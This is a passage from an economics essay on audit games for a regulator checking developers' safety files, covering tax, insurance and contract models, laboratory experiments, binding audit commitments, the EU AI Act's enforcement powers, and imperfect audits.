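The first published models of this game were about tax. Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, which dominated the subject until the 1980s, described an offender who weighs a gain against a fixed chance of punishment. This older theory often recommended the heaviest fine with the lowest chance of detection. In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) objected that the tax agency is also a player and adjusts its audits to what taxpayers do.

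In the model, taxpayers have either high or low incomes, and a high earner can save tax by reporting a low income. Some taxpayers are always honest, and the others report whatever pays best. The tax agency sees the report and decides whether to audit, and an audit always reveals the true income. The agency wants to maximize taxes and fines minus the cost of auditing. It never audits a report of high income, because nobody has a reason to falsely report a high income.

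If taxpayers are indifferent to risk, the solution closely resembles ours. Suppose a high earner who reports a low income saves 20 in tax if the agency doesn't audit the report, and pays the tax plus a fine of 30 if it does. An audit costs the agency 5. The agency then audits 20 / (20 + 30), or 40 per cent, of low-income reports. Of those reports, 5 / (20 + 30), or 10 per cent, are false, which is the cost of an audit divided by the amount the agency collects when it catches a false report.

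If the fine rises to 80, the audit rate falls to 20 per cent, as it would in our example, but the share of false reports also halves, to 5 per cent. The result differs from our example because the tax agency counts the fine as revenue, so a larger fine makes each audit more profitable. Graetz and colleagues also found that evasion does not depend on the fine when the agency cares only about uncovering hidden income.

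If our regulator could keep the penalty and valued the money like any other benefit, *x*\* would become *k* / (*d*(*L* + *F*)) = 3/78, and only one file in 26 would be a fabrication. Whether a heavier penalty reduces fabrication can therefore depend on who receives it. However, a regulator funded by penalties also has a reason to condemn genuine files. That danger is absent here only because the false-alarm rate is 0.

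A second result of the tax model is that total evasion stays the same when a larger proportion of taxpayers are willing to cheat, because each of them cheats less often. American officials at the time feared that taxpayers were becoming less honest. In our example, if 60 per cent of developers were willing to fabricate evidence, 28 per cent of those would do it, and if all were willing, 17 per cent would. The fabricated share is one sixth in both cases.

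This result qualifies the earlier argument that cheaper fabrication does harm by tempting reluctant developers. If more than a sixth of developers are already willing to fabricate, an increase in their number leaves the total amount of fabrication unchanged, because the regulator can respond with audits. If fewer than a sixth are willing, auditing isn't worthwhile for the regulator, and all of the willing fabricate. The tax model has the same outcome, with no audits and everyone who is prepared to cheat doing so. In this case, a decline in ethics does increase the total.

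Graetz and colleagues called their model an important first step and warned against basing policy on it. They also suggested applying the approach to food and drug regulation and to environmental regulation, where the regulated company, like a taxpayer, files the first report. That application differs from tax in an important way, because an honest high earner can escape audits by reporting a high income, while an honest developer's file looks like a fabricator's and is as likely to attract an audit.

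### Contracts and insurance

The payoffs in the tax model, as in our example, are fixed before the game starts. But a buyer who can't commit to audits may still be able to choose the terms of the deal, and so change the incentives to cheat and to check.

Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studied a principal who orders goods from an agent whose production cost may be high or low. The principal chooses the contract but cannot commit to an audit, so the contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to check. Khalil found that under the best contract, the agent earns no extra profit from its private knowledge of its cost, and an agent reporting a high cost produces more than it would if the principal knew that cost. Audits are also more frequent than they would be if the principal could commit to them.

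The larger order for agents who report a high cost helps explain the extra audits. An agent that overstates its cost by 1 a unit gains 10 on an order for 10 units and 20 on an order for 20, so a larger order takes more auditing to offset the temptation. With commitment, a principal could keep that order small to reduce the temptation. Our regulator has no order to adjust, because *V*, *e* and *f* are given. Commitment would let it remove fabrication at roughly the audit rate it already has, so Khalil's comparison of audit rates doesn't apply to the example.

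Insurance claims resemble safety files more closely, since the claimant asks for a payment on the strength of its own account. The standard reference is Picard's *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud* (1996). As Bourgeon and Picard summarise the result in *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers* (2012), an insurer that can commit to audits should deter fraud completely in the simplest models, whereas some fraud always remains if it can't. Honest policyholders pay for that fraud through their premiums. This is one difference from our example, where the regulator bears the loss. A regulator that charged applicants for its losses would likewise make honest applicants pay for fraud.

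Bourgeon and Picard give formulas for a version of the insurance game in which an audit always detects fraud. These imply that the fraudulent share of claims equals the cost of an audit divided by the payment claimed. For example, 5 per cent of claims are false if an audit costs 500 euros and the policy pays 10,000. This is *k*/(*dL*) again, with a detection rate of 1 and the payment in place of the loss.

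The insurer, however, writes the policy and can choose the payment. With a larger payment, the insurer loses more when it misses a false claim, so it has more reason to audit, and the rate of fraud falls. Bourgeon and Picard prove that if the insurer must pay honest claims in full, the best policy pays out more than the customer has lost. *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit* reports a similar distortion in lending, where an entrepreneur borrows more than the project needs if the financier can't commit to audits.

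An insurer can also make audits more profitable by finding reasons to cut honest claims. Suppose that auditing an honest claim reveals breaches of the small print that save the insurer an average of 2 per cent of the payment. In the example with 10,000 euros, each audit of an honest claim then recovers 200 euros of its 500-euro cost, and the fraudulent share falls from 5 per cent to about 3. If the average saving reached 5 per cent, the insurer would audit even if there were no fraud, and fraud would disappear. Bourgeon and Picard show that some of this nitpicking benefits customers, although it makes their cover less certain, and that it would be wasteful if the insurer could commit to auditing.

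A regulator could get the same effect less unpleasantly if it learned something useful from auditing genuine files. If what it learned about the technology from each such audit were worth 1, audits would break even at a fabricated share of (3 − 1) / (18 − 1), or 12 per cent instead of 17. A regulator that learns more from auditing honest developers will keep auditing at lower rates of fabrication.

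### What people do in the laboratory

The claim that a heavier penalty leaves cheating unchanged is surprising enough to need testing. Field studies of crime disagree about whether harsher sentences deter it. Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a punishment's severity from the effect of enforcement effort, which is difficult to do in the field.

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) and *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) report an experiment with 196 people in which half could steal and the other half could inspect. The potential thieves first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds, the computer then put people into new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one potential thief and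 received 10 for catching a theft. The punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, and sessions differed in which came first.

By the same reasoning as in our example, the theory predicts that thieves will steal half the time under either punishment, because an inspection costs half of what an inspector earns by catching a thief. It also predicts that inspectors will inspect 5/6 of the time under the light punishment and 5/25 of the time under the heavy one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds' averages.

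| | Light punishment | Heavy punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, sessions that began light | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, sessions that began heavy | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, sessions that began light | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, sessions that began heavy | 54–64% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when punishment became heavier, which the theory predicts but the older economics of crime does not. The drop was far smaller than predicted, though, and theft also fell. Rauhut and Junker found that punishment affected theft more strongly than it affected inspection.

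The thieves' behaviour shifted towards what was profitable given the inspection rates, but only partly. At an inspection rate of 35 per cent, a thief facing the heavy punishment would lose 8.75 points on average for a gain of 5, so nobody should have stolen. At 52 per cent, the average loss from the light punishment was about 3 points, so everybody should have stolen.

Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce this pattern with simulated players who act on the average of their past experience, plus varying amounts of random noise. The simulation matched the data well when noise made up about half of each decision. They concluded that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. The fit supports that conclusion less than it appears to, because they could choose the amount of noise after seeing the results, and because other explanations, such as a dislike of being caught, could also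 produce less theft under heavier punishment.

The theory also implies that paying inspectors more for a catch should reduce crime without increasing inspection. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 people. Crime fell as predicted, but inspections rose. The fall in crime supports the claim that matters most for a regulator, that fabrication falls when auditing becomes more worthwhile to the auditor. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives as well as their opponents', whereas in equilibrium each side's behavior depends only on the other side's incentives.

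The results of a newer experiment depart further from the prediction about penalties. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points intended for a charity. Another chose a detection probability between 25 and 85 per cent, with higher probabilities costing more. The first member knew the sanction but not the detection probability.

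When a participant chose the sanction, higher sanctions went with higher detection probabilities, the opposite of what the audit game predicts. When a computer drew the sanction at random, the detection probability didn't vary with it. The random draws are the fairer test of the penalty's own effect, because an enforcer may also infer from a chosen sanction how seriously a colleague takes the offence. However, these enforcers were protecting a charity and, unlike Rauhut's inspectors, received no reward for a catch. They also played only once, so they had no chance to discover that inspections were finding nothing.

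Friehe and colleagues also paid potential takers for correctly guessing the detection probability at each level of the sanction. The takers' average guess hardly changed with the sanction. In the audit game, a developer is supposed to infer that a heavier penalty will lead to fewer audits. If real developers don't infer this, a heavier penalty will deter some of them until they learn from experience that audits have become rarer. Rauhut found that people learn slowly in such games.

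A more basic objection to the solution is that the regulator is indifferent between auditing and approving in equilibrium, so it has no reason to audit at a rate of exactly 0.20 rather than some other rate. Few officials or developers make decisions at random, and it is unclear what would keep the audit rate at that level.

Departures from the equilibrium rates tend to correct themselves. If audits fall to one file in ten, fabrication rises until audits are worthwhile, and if audits rise to one in three, fabrication falls until they no longer are. In Rauhut and Junker's noise-free simulations, players averaged the equilibrium rates over 1,000 rounds without knowing anything about their opponents' payoffs, but the rates swung widely around those averages. An agency that revises its audit programme once a year might therefore spend several years well above or below one file in five, and the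 fabricated share in any one year could be far from one sixth.

A mixed equilibrium doesn't require anyone to choose at random. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that it can also describe players who each make a definite choice but differ slightly in ways their opponents can't see. Suppose developers differ in their reluctance to lie, and a sixth of them would lie for a gain of 4.5. If the regulator audits 15 per cent of files, fabricating beats testing by 18 − 0.15 × 90 = 4.5, so that sixth fabricates and the rest test. The regulator can audit the 15 per cent of files that are cheapest to check, as long as developers can't tell which those will be.

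## What changes when the regulator can bind itself

Suppose a law obliges the regulator to audit slightly more than one file in five, drawn at random, and to approve every file that no audit exposes. Testing is then more profitable than fabricating, so every developer tests and the audits find nothing. With 600 files, the regulator spends about 360 on about 120 audits. An official who judged the programme by how many fabrications it caught would cancel it. If developers had already tested this year's products, cancelling this year's audits would save about 360 and let no fabrication through. But developers who foresee the cancellation will fabricate, so the regulator does better if it cannot cancel.

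### What the promise is worth

| | Audit rate | Fabricated share | Regulator's payoff per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rate just above 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 9.4 |
| Audits without commitment | 0.20 | 1/6 | 3.33 |
| No audits | 0 | no files submitted | 0 |

The regulator does about the same number of audits whether or not it has bound itself, and only the share of files that are fabricated differs. Without commitment, the regulator loses the 1,000 it would have gained if the developers who submitted the 100 fabricated files had tested their products. It loses another 2,640 from the 88 fabrications that go undetected. These two losses account for the whole difference between the 5,640 it gets with the binding rate and the 2,000 it gets without it. Ordinary developers get 30 in both cases, so they have no reason to oppose the law.

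The rate has to be just above 0.20 because at exactly 0.20 developers are indifferent between testing and fabricating. They could all fabricate, and a regulator bound to approve whatever it doesn't expose would then lose 27 per file. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, judge every audit policy by the worst equilibrium it allows, and prove that an optimal policy may not exist by this standard. In our example, a rate of 0.201 beats 0.21 and 0.2001 beats both, but at 0.20 the worst equilibrium is the one in which every developer fabricates.

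The law must cover approvals as well as audits. If the regulator had to audit a fifth of the files but could refuse the rest, trust could stay collapsed even while a fully funded audit office had no work.

Commitment also changes how the penalty and the audit cost affect the regulator. Without commitment, raising the penalty from 100 to 250 leaves the regulator's payoff at 3.33. With commitment, the same increase lowers the necessary audit rate to 0.10 and raises the payoff to 9.7. Das and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit can only help the principal. Commitment also makes expensive audits usable. At a cost of 6 per audit, a regulator without commitment never audits and refuses everything, while one with commitment spends 1.2 per file on audits and has a payoff of 8.8.

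Concealers make the contrast sharper. Suppose 5 developers in 100 are concealers. If the regulator commits to an audit rate just above 0.20, they still submit, and its payoff from the 100 developers is 758. If it commits to a rate just above 0.53, they stay away, and its payoff from the other 95 is 798, despite paying for far more audits. The higher rate becomes the better choice once concealers exceed about 3.6 per cent of developers. A regulator that cannot bind itself would keep auditing one file in five until concealers made up a sixth of developers. Commitment can therefore mean more auditing, the opposite of what Khalil found for a buyer who could adjust the size of the order.

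### Contracts that take the promise for granted

Much of the economics of auditing assumes that the auditor can commit to an audit policy. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) began this tradition with a model in which other people can't see a person's income unless someone pays to verify it. The best contract resembles a loan. A borrower who owes 60 and reports an income of at least 60 pays the 60. One who reports 40 is audited, and the lender takes the 40. Borrowers gain nothing by underreporting, so every audit confirms the report, and a lender who could back out would rather not pay for the audit. Townsend ruled this out by considering only contracts under which people submit to verification and honour claims as agreed beforehand.

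In Townsend's contract, the lender verifies every low report. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that random audits do better. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009) explain why for insurance in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*. If the insurer audits every claim and always detects fraud, cheating is strictly worse than honesty, so the insurer can cut audits a little without tempting anyone. In our example, when the regulator audits every file, a fabricator expects −42 and an honest developer 30. The regulator can cut audits by almost four fifths before fabrication becomes as attractive as honesty, saving 2.4 per file.

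Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) lets the principal use rewards too. The principal wants a payment from someone whose wealth it doesn't know. In an efficient scheme, richer people pay more before any audit and are less likely to be audited, and people get a rebate after an audit. A safety regulator could copy the rebate by, for example, charging every applicant 7.5 and paying 50 to each one that passes an audit. At an audit rate of 0.15, honest developers get their 7.5 back on average, while fabricators, who pass only 40 per cent of audits, get back 3. The difference of 4.5 is just enough to make up for the audits the regulator no longer does.

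But the rebate makes the regulator's promise to audit harder to keep. Skipping an audit of a genuine file used to save the regulator 3 and now saves it 53. Any reward for passing an audit has this effect if the auditing body pays it, so a regulator whose commitment is weak should probably not offer one.

### Announcing the odds

The same idea appears in arms-control theory. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, studied a player who has promised to perform a duty and an inspector who occasionally checks. The inspector may announce its odds of inspecting, but the other player can't threaten to cheat in response because it has already promised not to. This makes the inspector the natural leader, the player who fixes a strategy first and lets the other respond.

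In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved that a player who commits to a random strategy before the opponent chooses does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both choose at the same time. In the audit game, the regulator could achieve this by announcing an audit rate slightly above the one it would have used anyway.

In a two-period example, committing to announced inspection odds deters violations only until the inspector's visit has been used. A firm can break a rule in either period, gaining 1 if it escapes and losing 1 if caught, and the inspector can visit only once. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) derives a formula that gives a one-third probability of visiting in the first period. Without a commitment to these odds, the firm sometimes breaks the rule while the visit is still to come, but with one it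 obeys until the visit has taken place. After a first-period visit, the firm knows it cannot be caught, so it breaks the rule in the second period.

Computer scientists have since worked on choosing the odds and the punishment together. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The hospital can audit one of many record accesses. It publishes the probability of auditing each and a level of punishment, and the employee then picks the violation that benefits them most. Because the odds are public, the system does not rely on secrecy, a principle borrowed from cryptography. Punishment also harms the hospital, because a fearful workplace is less productive.

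That cost is a reason to limit penalties. Suppose each extra 100 of penalty costs our regulator 0.1 per file, perhaps because small developers with sound products stay away. Penalties and audits together then cost 0.70 per file with the penalty at 100, 0.55 at 250, which is the lowest total, and 0.60 at 400. The calculation becomes difficult with many targets, because the violator's expected punishment depends on the chance of an audit multiplied by the size of the punishment. Blocki and colleagues provide an algorithm that approximates the best answer as closely as the user wants. A follow-up, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), adds several auditors who can each check only some targets, and lets the punishment differ between targets.

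### Minimum rates and half-believed promises

Few agencies can bind themselves to a complete audit policy, but a legislature can require a minimum. Suppose it requires the regulator to audit 10 per cent of files and lets the regulator decide whether to audit more. The regulator then audits another 10 per cent, reaching the 20 per cent it would have audited anyway. The compulsory audits replace half of the voluntary ones, and the fabricated share is still one sixth.

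| Compulsory minimum | Total audit rate | Fabricated share | Regulator's payoff per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1/6 | 3.33 |
| 10% | 20% | 1/6 | 3.33 |
| 19% | 20% | 1/6 | 3.33 |
| 21% | 21% | 0 | 9.37 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 8.80 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 7.00 |

A minimum audit rate set slightly too low achieves nothing, while one twice as high as necessary still delivers most of the benefit. Legislators will rarely know *e*, *f* or *d* well enough to calculate the threshold, so they should set the minimum well above their best guess. An evaluation of a 10 per cent minimum would show no effect on fabrication, and people might wrongly conclude that compulsory audits don't work.

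A legislature can count audits more easily than it can judge their quality, and an official who expects every file to be genuine has little reason to look hard. If quick audits detect 30 per cent of fabrications instead of 60, an audit rate of 21 per cent no longer deters fabrication, even though the regulator still meets the legal minimum. A fabricator then loses only 9.45 on average, less than the 18 saved by fabricating, and the rate needed for deterrence rises to 40 per cent. A minimum rate therefore needs some check on the quality of audits, such as planting a few fabricated files among those that the auditors receive.

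Regulators can also make promises that developers only partly believe. If the regulator announces that it will audit every file, a developer who believes this with probability *p*, and otherwise expects no audits, expects to lose 0.6 × 150 × *p* = 90*p* by fabricating. That loss reaches 18 when *p* is 0.20, so the promise can deter even a developer who thinks it will probably be broken. But the regulator can't create this belief just by making the announcement more forceful. Developers need a reason to believe it, such as a new statute or a hired inspectorate, and in later rounds they will have seen whether the audits took place.

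China tried an announcement of this kind in 2015, after the applications had been submitted. On 22 July its drug regulator, then the China Food and Drug Administration, told the applicants behind 1,622 pending drug applications to check their clinical-trial data and warned that inspections would follow. Applicants who found problems could withdraw until 25 August. By that date they had withdrawn 317 applications, about a fifth, and over the following months the total passed a thousand.

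In our example, an announcement made this late has to be more credible. The fabricator has already spent its 2, and keeping the file in is worth 50 − 90*p*. Withdrawing is worth 30 if it can then do the tests and apply again, so it withdraws once *p* exceeds 0.22. A concealer gets nothing by withdrawing, so it keeps its file in until *p* reaches 0.56. The scale of the Chinese withdrawals suggests that many applicants thought an inspection was likely and feared what it would find.

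An applicant with honest but badly kept records may also prefer to withdraw, so some press reports were wrong to treat the withdrawals as a count of fraud. With our numbers, an honest developer certain of an inspection would withdraw if inspectors condemned more than one genuine file in three. The order was also a one-time surprise that cleared a backlog. Whether it changed how companies ran their next trials depends on what they believed about later inspections.

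### Binding the approval instead of the audit

A regulator that can bind only one of its instruments has to choose which. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies this choice for a regulator that sets a firm's pollution limit. The regulator wants the strictest limit the firm would accept rather than shut down, but only the firm knows what that is. The regulator can find out through a costly inspection. Neither side pays the other, and the firm can always shut down.

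If the regulator can commit in advance to both its pollution limits and its inspections, it gives the cleanest firms a common limit and never inspects them. It inspects the middle group at random and drives the dirtiest firms out. A truthful firm in the middle group gets a laxer limit if it is inspected than if it is not. This reward resembles the rebate in Border and Sobel, and it lets the regulator inspect less. But the regulator must then allow more pollution than it knows to be necessary, which Ahmadzadeh regards as hard to sustain in practice.

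Suppose instead that the regulator can bind only its limits, not its inspections. It can still make inspections credible. For any firm that sends the message calling for an inspection, it fixes in advance the limit that will apply without one, and makes that limit so strict that the firm would reject it. If the regulator then skips the inspection, the firm leaves and the regulator gets nothing, so it prefers to inspect. The regulator does as well as it would by binding both its limits and its inspections and never inspecting at random.

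If the regulator can commit only to its inspections, its payoff is never higher than when it commits to the limits, and the two are equal if every firm is worth the cost of an inspection. The regulator still sets each limit after the fact, so if the uninspected firms include many it would like to drive out, it may be tempted to relax the limit and keep some of them. To remove that temptation, it has to inspect some inefficient firms that it would otherwise have excluded.

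Ahmadzadeh gives a real case of each. Federal law fixes the US Environmental Protection Agency's emission standards, but Congress sets its enforcement budget each year, so the agency can't promise to audit a set percentage of firms. In the first phase of the European carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, the law required accredited auditors to verify emissions, but governments under pressure from industry handed out so many free allowances that the carbon price fell almost to zero.

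In the audit game, the equivalent of a binding limit is a rule about approvals. Suppose the law forbids the regulator to approve a file it hasn't audited, but doesn't require it to audit. Every developer who expects an audit runs the tests. The regulator then gets a payoff of 10 − 3 = 7 per file if it audits and 0 if it refuses the file, so it audits. That is more than double the 3.33 per file it got without commitment.

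A lottery recovers most of the rest. After the files come in, the regulator publicly draws slightly more than a fifth of them. It must audit a drawn file before approving it, and it approves the others unread. For a drawn file, auditing is again better than refusing, with a payoff of 7 rather than 0. For the others, the regulator already prefers to skip the audit. Its payoff is 9.4, the same as if it had bound its audit rate directly. The lottery is our own extension of Ahmadzadeh's idea. It is practical because outsiders can see which files were drawn and which products were approved, but they can't easily see how often or how hard an agency audits. The regulator could still cheat by giving a drawn file a quick look and calling that an audit.

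Delegation is another way around the problem. Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, considered a government that can't commit to a tax-audit policy but can hand the work to a separate agency and fix its rewards. In our example, the result depends on how those rewards are set. An audit office that is paid 60 for each fabrication it exposes, and otherwise shares the regulator's interests, keeps auditing until the fabricated share falls to 3 / (0.6 × 90), or 5.6 per cent. The share never reaches zero, because the office earns nothing when there are no fabrications to find. If the government instead covers the cost of auditing up to 21 per cent of files, whatever the audits find, the office loses nothing by continuing when all the files are genuine.

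Dionne and colleagues draw a similar lesson for insurers. To deter fraud, an insurer must carry out some investigations that are likely to cost more than they recover, so a manager who insists that each one pay for itself will undo the policy. The government can abolish the office too, but that takes a public decision, whereas an agency can drop a single audit without anyone noticing.

### When evidence cannot be forged

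*Evidence Games* (2017), by Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry, studies people who can withhold evidence but cannot invent it, as in the unraveling argument, and who all want the highest reward they can get. Under the paper's conditions, a decision-maker does no better by committing to a reward scheme in advance than by deciding after seeing the evidence.

In an invented example, a regulator decides how many hospitals may use a product and wants the number to match the product's quality. Its loss is the square of its error. Some developers have a good test record and a product of quality 10, and some have a poor record and a product of quality 2. Others, as numerous as those with a poor record, have no record through no fault of their own, and their products have quality 6. Developers with a poor record hide it, so the average quality among silent developers is 4, and the regulator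 allows them 4 hospitals. Committing in advance to a different number would not help. The regulator would like to allow 6 hospitals to developers with no record and 2 to those with a poor one, but it can't tell them apart, and 4 is the best single number for both groups together. If it promised only 2 to every silent developer, the number would be right for the poor products but 4 too low for the others.

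Here the regulator never has to do anything afterwards that it would rather avoid, whereas in the audit game deterrence requires it to pay 3 for checks that it expects to find nothing. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman extended the result about commitment to a wider class of problems with evidence in 2019. Erlanson and Kleiner's *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2020) points out that this result does not carry over to models in which the decision-maker pays to verify claims. The value of commitment therefore depends on how easily developers can forge evidence. A regulator that received only unforgeable records would have much less need to bind itself, at least where it knew which records ought to exist.

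### What a fixed rule gives up

A regulator bound to a random audit rate can't use what it knows about individual files. Suppose half of all fabricated files carry some warning sign that developers can't control, such as a complaint from a former employee, and one genuine file in ten does. If the regulator audits 40 per cent of the flagged files and none of the others, the probability of an audit is still 0.20 for a fabricator but only 0.04 for an honest developer. If it audits just above 40 per cent of flagged files, full deterrence costs 0.12 per file, compared with 0.60 under a law that required random audits of a fifth of all files.

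This kind of targeting still needs commitment, because once every developer tests, even the flagged files are genuine. Dionne and colleagues reach this conclusion in their model of insurance claims, which they fitted to data from a large European insurer. In the model, the insurer does best by sending a claim to a special investigation unit when the warning signs are strong enough. The audit is effectively random for a claimant who can't see or control those signs, although the insurer doesn't choose claims at random.

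A regulator sometimes does better by not committing in advance. In *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, Leshem and Tabbach (2012) consider offences that the authorities can see, such as oil spills, where catching the offender also repairs some of the harm. An authority can promise to investigate every spill with the same intensity, which deters polluters but wastes effort on small spills. Or it can wait and match its effort to the size of the spill. A polluter who expects this has a reason to spill less, to avoid attracting attention. Leshem and Tabbach show that waiting is better when the penalty is low, because a promise to investigate then deters little, and that committing is better when the marginal cost of enforcement rises slowly.

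The argument assumes that the authority can't promise a response that varies with the size of the offence, and that it can see how large the offence is. Fabrication in a safety file isn't visible until someone audits the file, so a regulator can't match its audit effort to the offence. The argument applies better to accidents after approval, when the regulator can see how much harm a product has done before deciding how closely to examine the file behind it.

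Field evidence favours discretion more strongly. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose itself, which it concentrated on the plants it expected to pollute most. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

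This is a serious warning for anyone drafting a minimum audit rate, though the comparison with safety files is imperfect. The Gujarat regulator had some idea of which plants were dirty, even if the researchers judged its information poor. A regulator facing 600 equally polished files may have no idea which to audit, and then it can do no better than choosing at random. If it does have useful signs, a law can fix the total number of audits and let the regulator choose whom to audit, provided that every developer still faces a high enough chance of an audit if it fabricates.

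### A power to inspect and a duty to inspect

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission wide powers without fixing how often it must use them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents from providers of these models. If the documents don't settle whether a provider has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can also evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

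In the game's terms, the Act sets a penalty and a means of detection but no audit rate. It lets the Commission decide whether to evaluate a model, so the Commission will audit when it thinks an audit is worthwhile. That puts it in the position of the regulator without commitment, which keeps auditing only while it suspects that some evidence is fabricated. The game fits imperfectly, because these companies don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model. But the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, so a company can still lose market access.

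A legislature could turn such a power into a duty without fixing a rate. Ahmadzadeh considers a regulator that must inspect any firm that asks and is otherwise free to act as it likes. If every firm is worth the cost of an inspection, this duty alone gives the regulator as much as it could get by committing to all its limits and inspections, if none of them could be random.

The same duty would help an honest developer during a collapse of trust. If developers could insist on an audit, a fabricator or concealer who asked for one would expect to lose 42, so the regulator could infer that whoever asks has done the work. It would approve each file that passed the audit, which would give the regulator 7 instead of nothing and the developer its 30.

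## Audits that miss fabrication or accuse the honest

A right to demand an audit helps an honest developer only if auditors can recognise honest work. If auditors never condemn a genuine file, a developer who tests and asks for an audit gets 30. A condemned developer loses an approval worth 50 and incurs a penalty of 100, so the expected payoff falls to 15 if auditors condemn one genuine file in ten, and to zero if they condemn one in five.

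The auditors in the example have so far missed 40 per cent of fabrications and never accused an honest developer. Real auditors could miss more fabrications and accuse some honest developers.

### When audits miss more fabrications

A lower detection rate, *d*, makes an audit less of a deterrent to fabricators and less useful to the regulator. If the regulator can't commit to an audit rate in advance, the audit rate and the fabricated share therefore both rise. When *d* falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the regulator audits 24 per cent of files instead of 20, and the fabricated share rises from 16.7 to 20 per cent. Someone who saw only the audit rates and fabricated shares might wrongly conclude that auditing encourages fabrication.

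The regulator gives up auditing if audits are too inaccurate. An audit is worth most when a quarter of the files are fabricated, because the regulator is then indifferent between approving and refusing an unaudited file. The audit then has a 0.25*d* chance of preventing a loss of 30, so it is worth 7.5*d*. This covers its cost of 3 only if *d* is at least 0.4. If *d* is lower, the regulator never audits, whatever share of the files is fabricated, and trust collapses.

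More convincing fabrication is therefore more dangerous than cheaper fabrication. When *f* fell, the regulator audited more and the fabricated share stayed at one sixth. If language models also make it easier to invent raw records that agree with the file, *d* falls and extra audits can't fully make up for it. Near the limit, the outcome changes abruptly. When *d* is 0.41, about three quarters of files are genuine and the regulator approves most of them, but when *d* is 0.39, it refuses them all.

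A regulator that can commit to an audit policy in advance can deter fabrication with much worse audits. Auditing every file deters ordinary developers unless *d* is below 0.12.

Missed lies do the most damage when liars who are caught face no penalty. *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing* (Banks, 1989) models an agency that asks a legislature for money and alone knows what its services cost. The legislature can accept the request, reject it, or pay for an audit and set the budget at the true cost. It audits only when it expects the benefit to exceed the audit's price.

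Suppose that, in such a setting, a service costs either 40 or 80, and an agency whose service costs 40 asks for 80. If audits always reveal the truth, an agency that is sure of an audit gains nothing by overstating its cost. If audits miss 40 per cent of overstatements, the agency expects to keep 16, which is 40 per cent of the extra 40, even when the legislature audits every request. It would gain less from a truthful request that only covered its costs. Every agency would then ask for 80, and the legislature could not infer an agency's cost from its request. The audit game can tolerate the same proportion of misses because a fabricator risks a penalty of 100 and an honest developer earns 30.

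### When audits accuse the honest

Suppose that an audit condemns a genuine file with probability *a*, and that its developer then loses the approval and pays the penalty, as a fabricator would. A developer who tests now gets *V* − *e* − *qa*(*V* + *F*), and one who fabricates gets *V* − *f* − *qd*(*V* + *F*). Setting the two equal gives

*q*\* = (*e* − *f*) / ((*d* − *a*)(*V* + *F*)).

Developers respond to the difference between the rate at which audits catch fabrication and the rate at which they wrongly accuse honest developers. If honest and dishonest developers are equally likely to be punished, the threat of punishment gives them no reason to be honest.

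False alarms also make audits more expensive for the regulator, which loses the gain of *B* whenever it refuses a sound product. An audit breaks even when the loss it prevents equals its price plus the approvals it wrongly destroys:

*xdL* = *k* + (1 − *x*)*aB*, so *x*\* = (*k* + *aB*) / (*dL* + *aB*).

When *a* is 0.1, the audit rate is 18 / (0.5 × 150) = 0.24 and the fabricated share is 4/19, or 21 per cent. When *a* is 0.2, the audit rate rises to 0.30 and the fabricated share to 25 per cent, the most the regulator can accept before it refuses unaudited files. Audits are worth having in the example only if *d* − *a* is at least 0.4, so an auditor who catches 90 per cent of fabrications but condemns half of all genuine files is no more useful than one who catches 40 per cent and condemns no genuine files.

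| Detection rate *d* | False-alarm rate *a* | Audit rate *q*\* | Fabricated share *x*\* | Chance of fabrication after a passed audit | Honest developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.13 | 11.1% | 1.2% | 30 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 16.7% | 7.4% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 | 20.0% | 11.1% | 30 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.30 | 25.0% | 16.7% | 30 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 21.1% | 10.6% | 26.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 25.0% | 14.3% | 21 |

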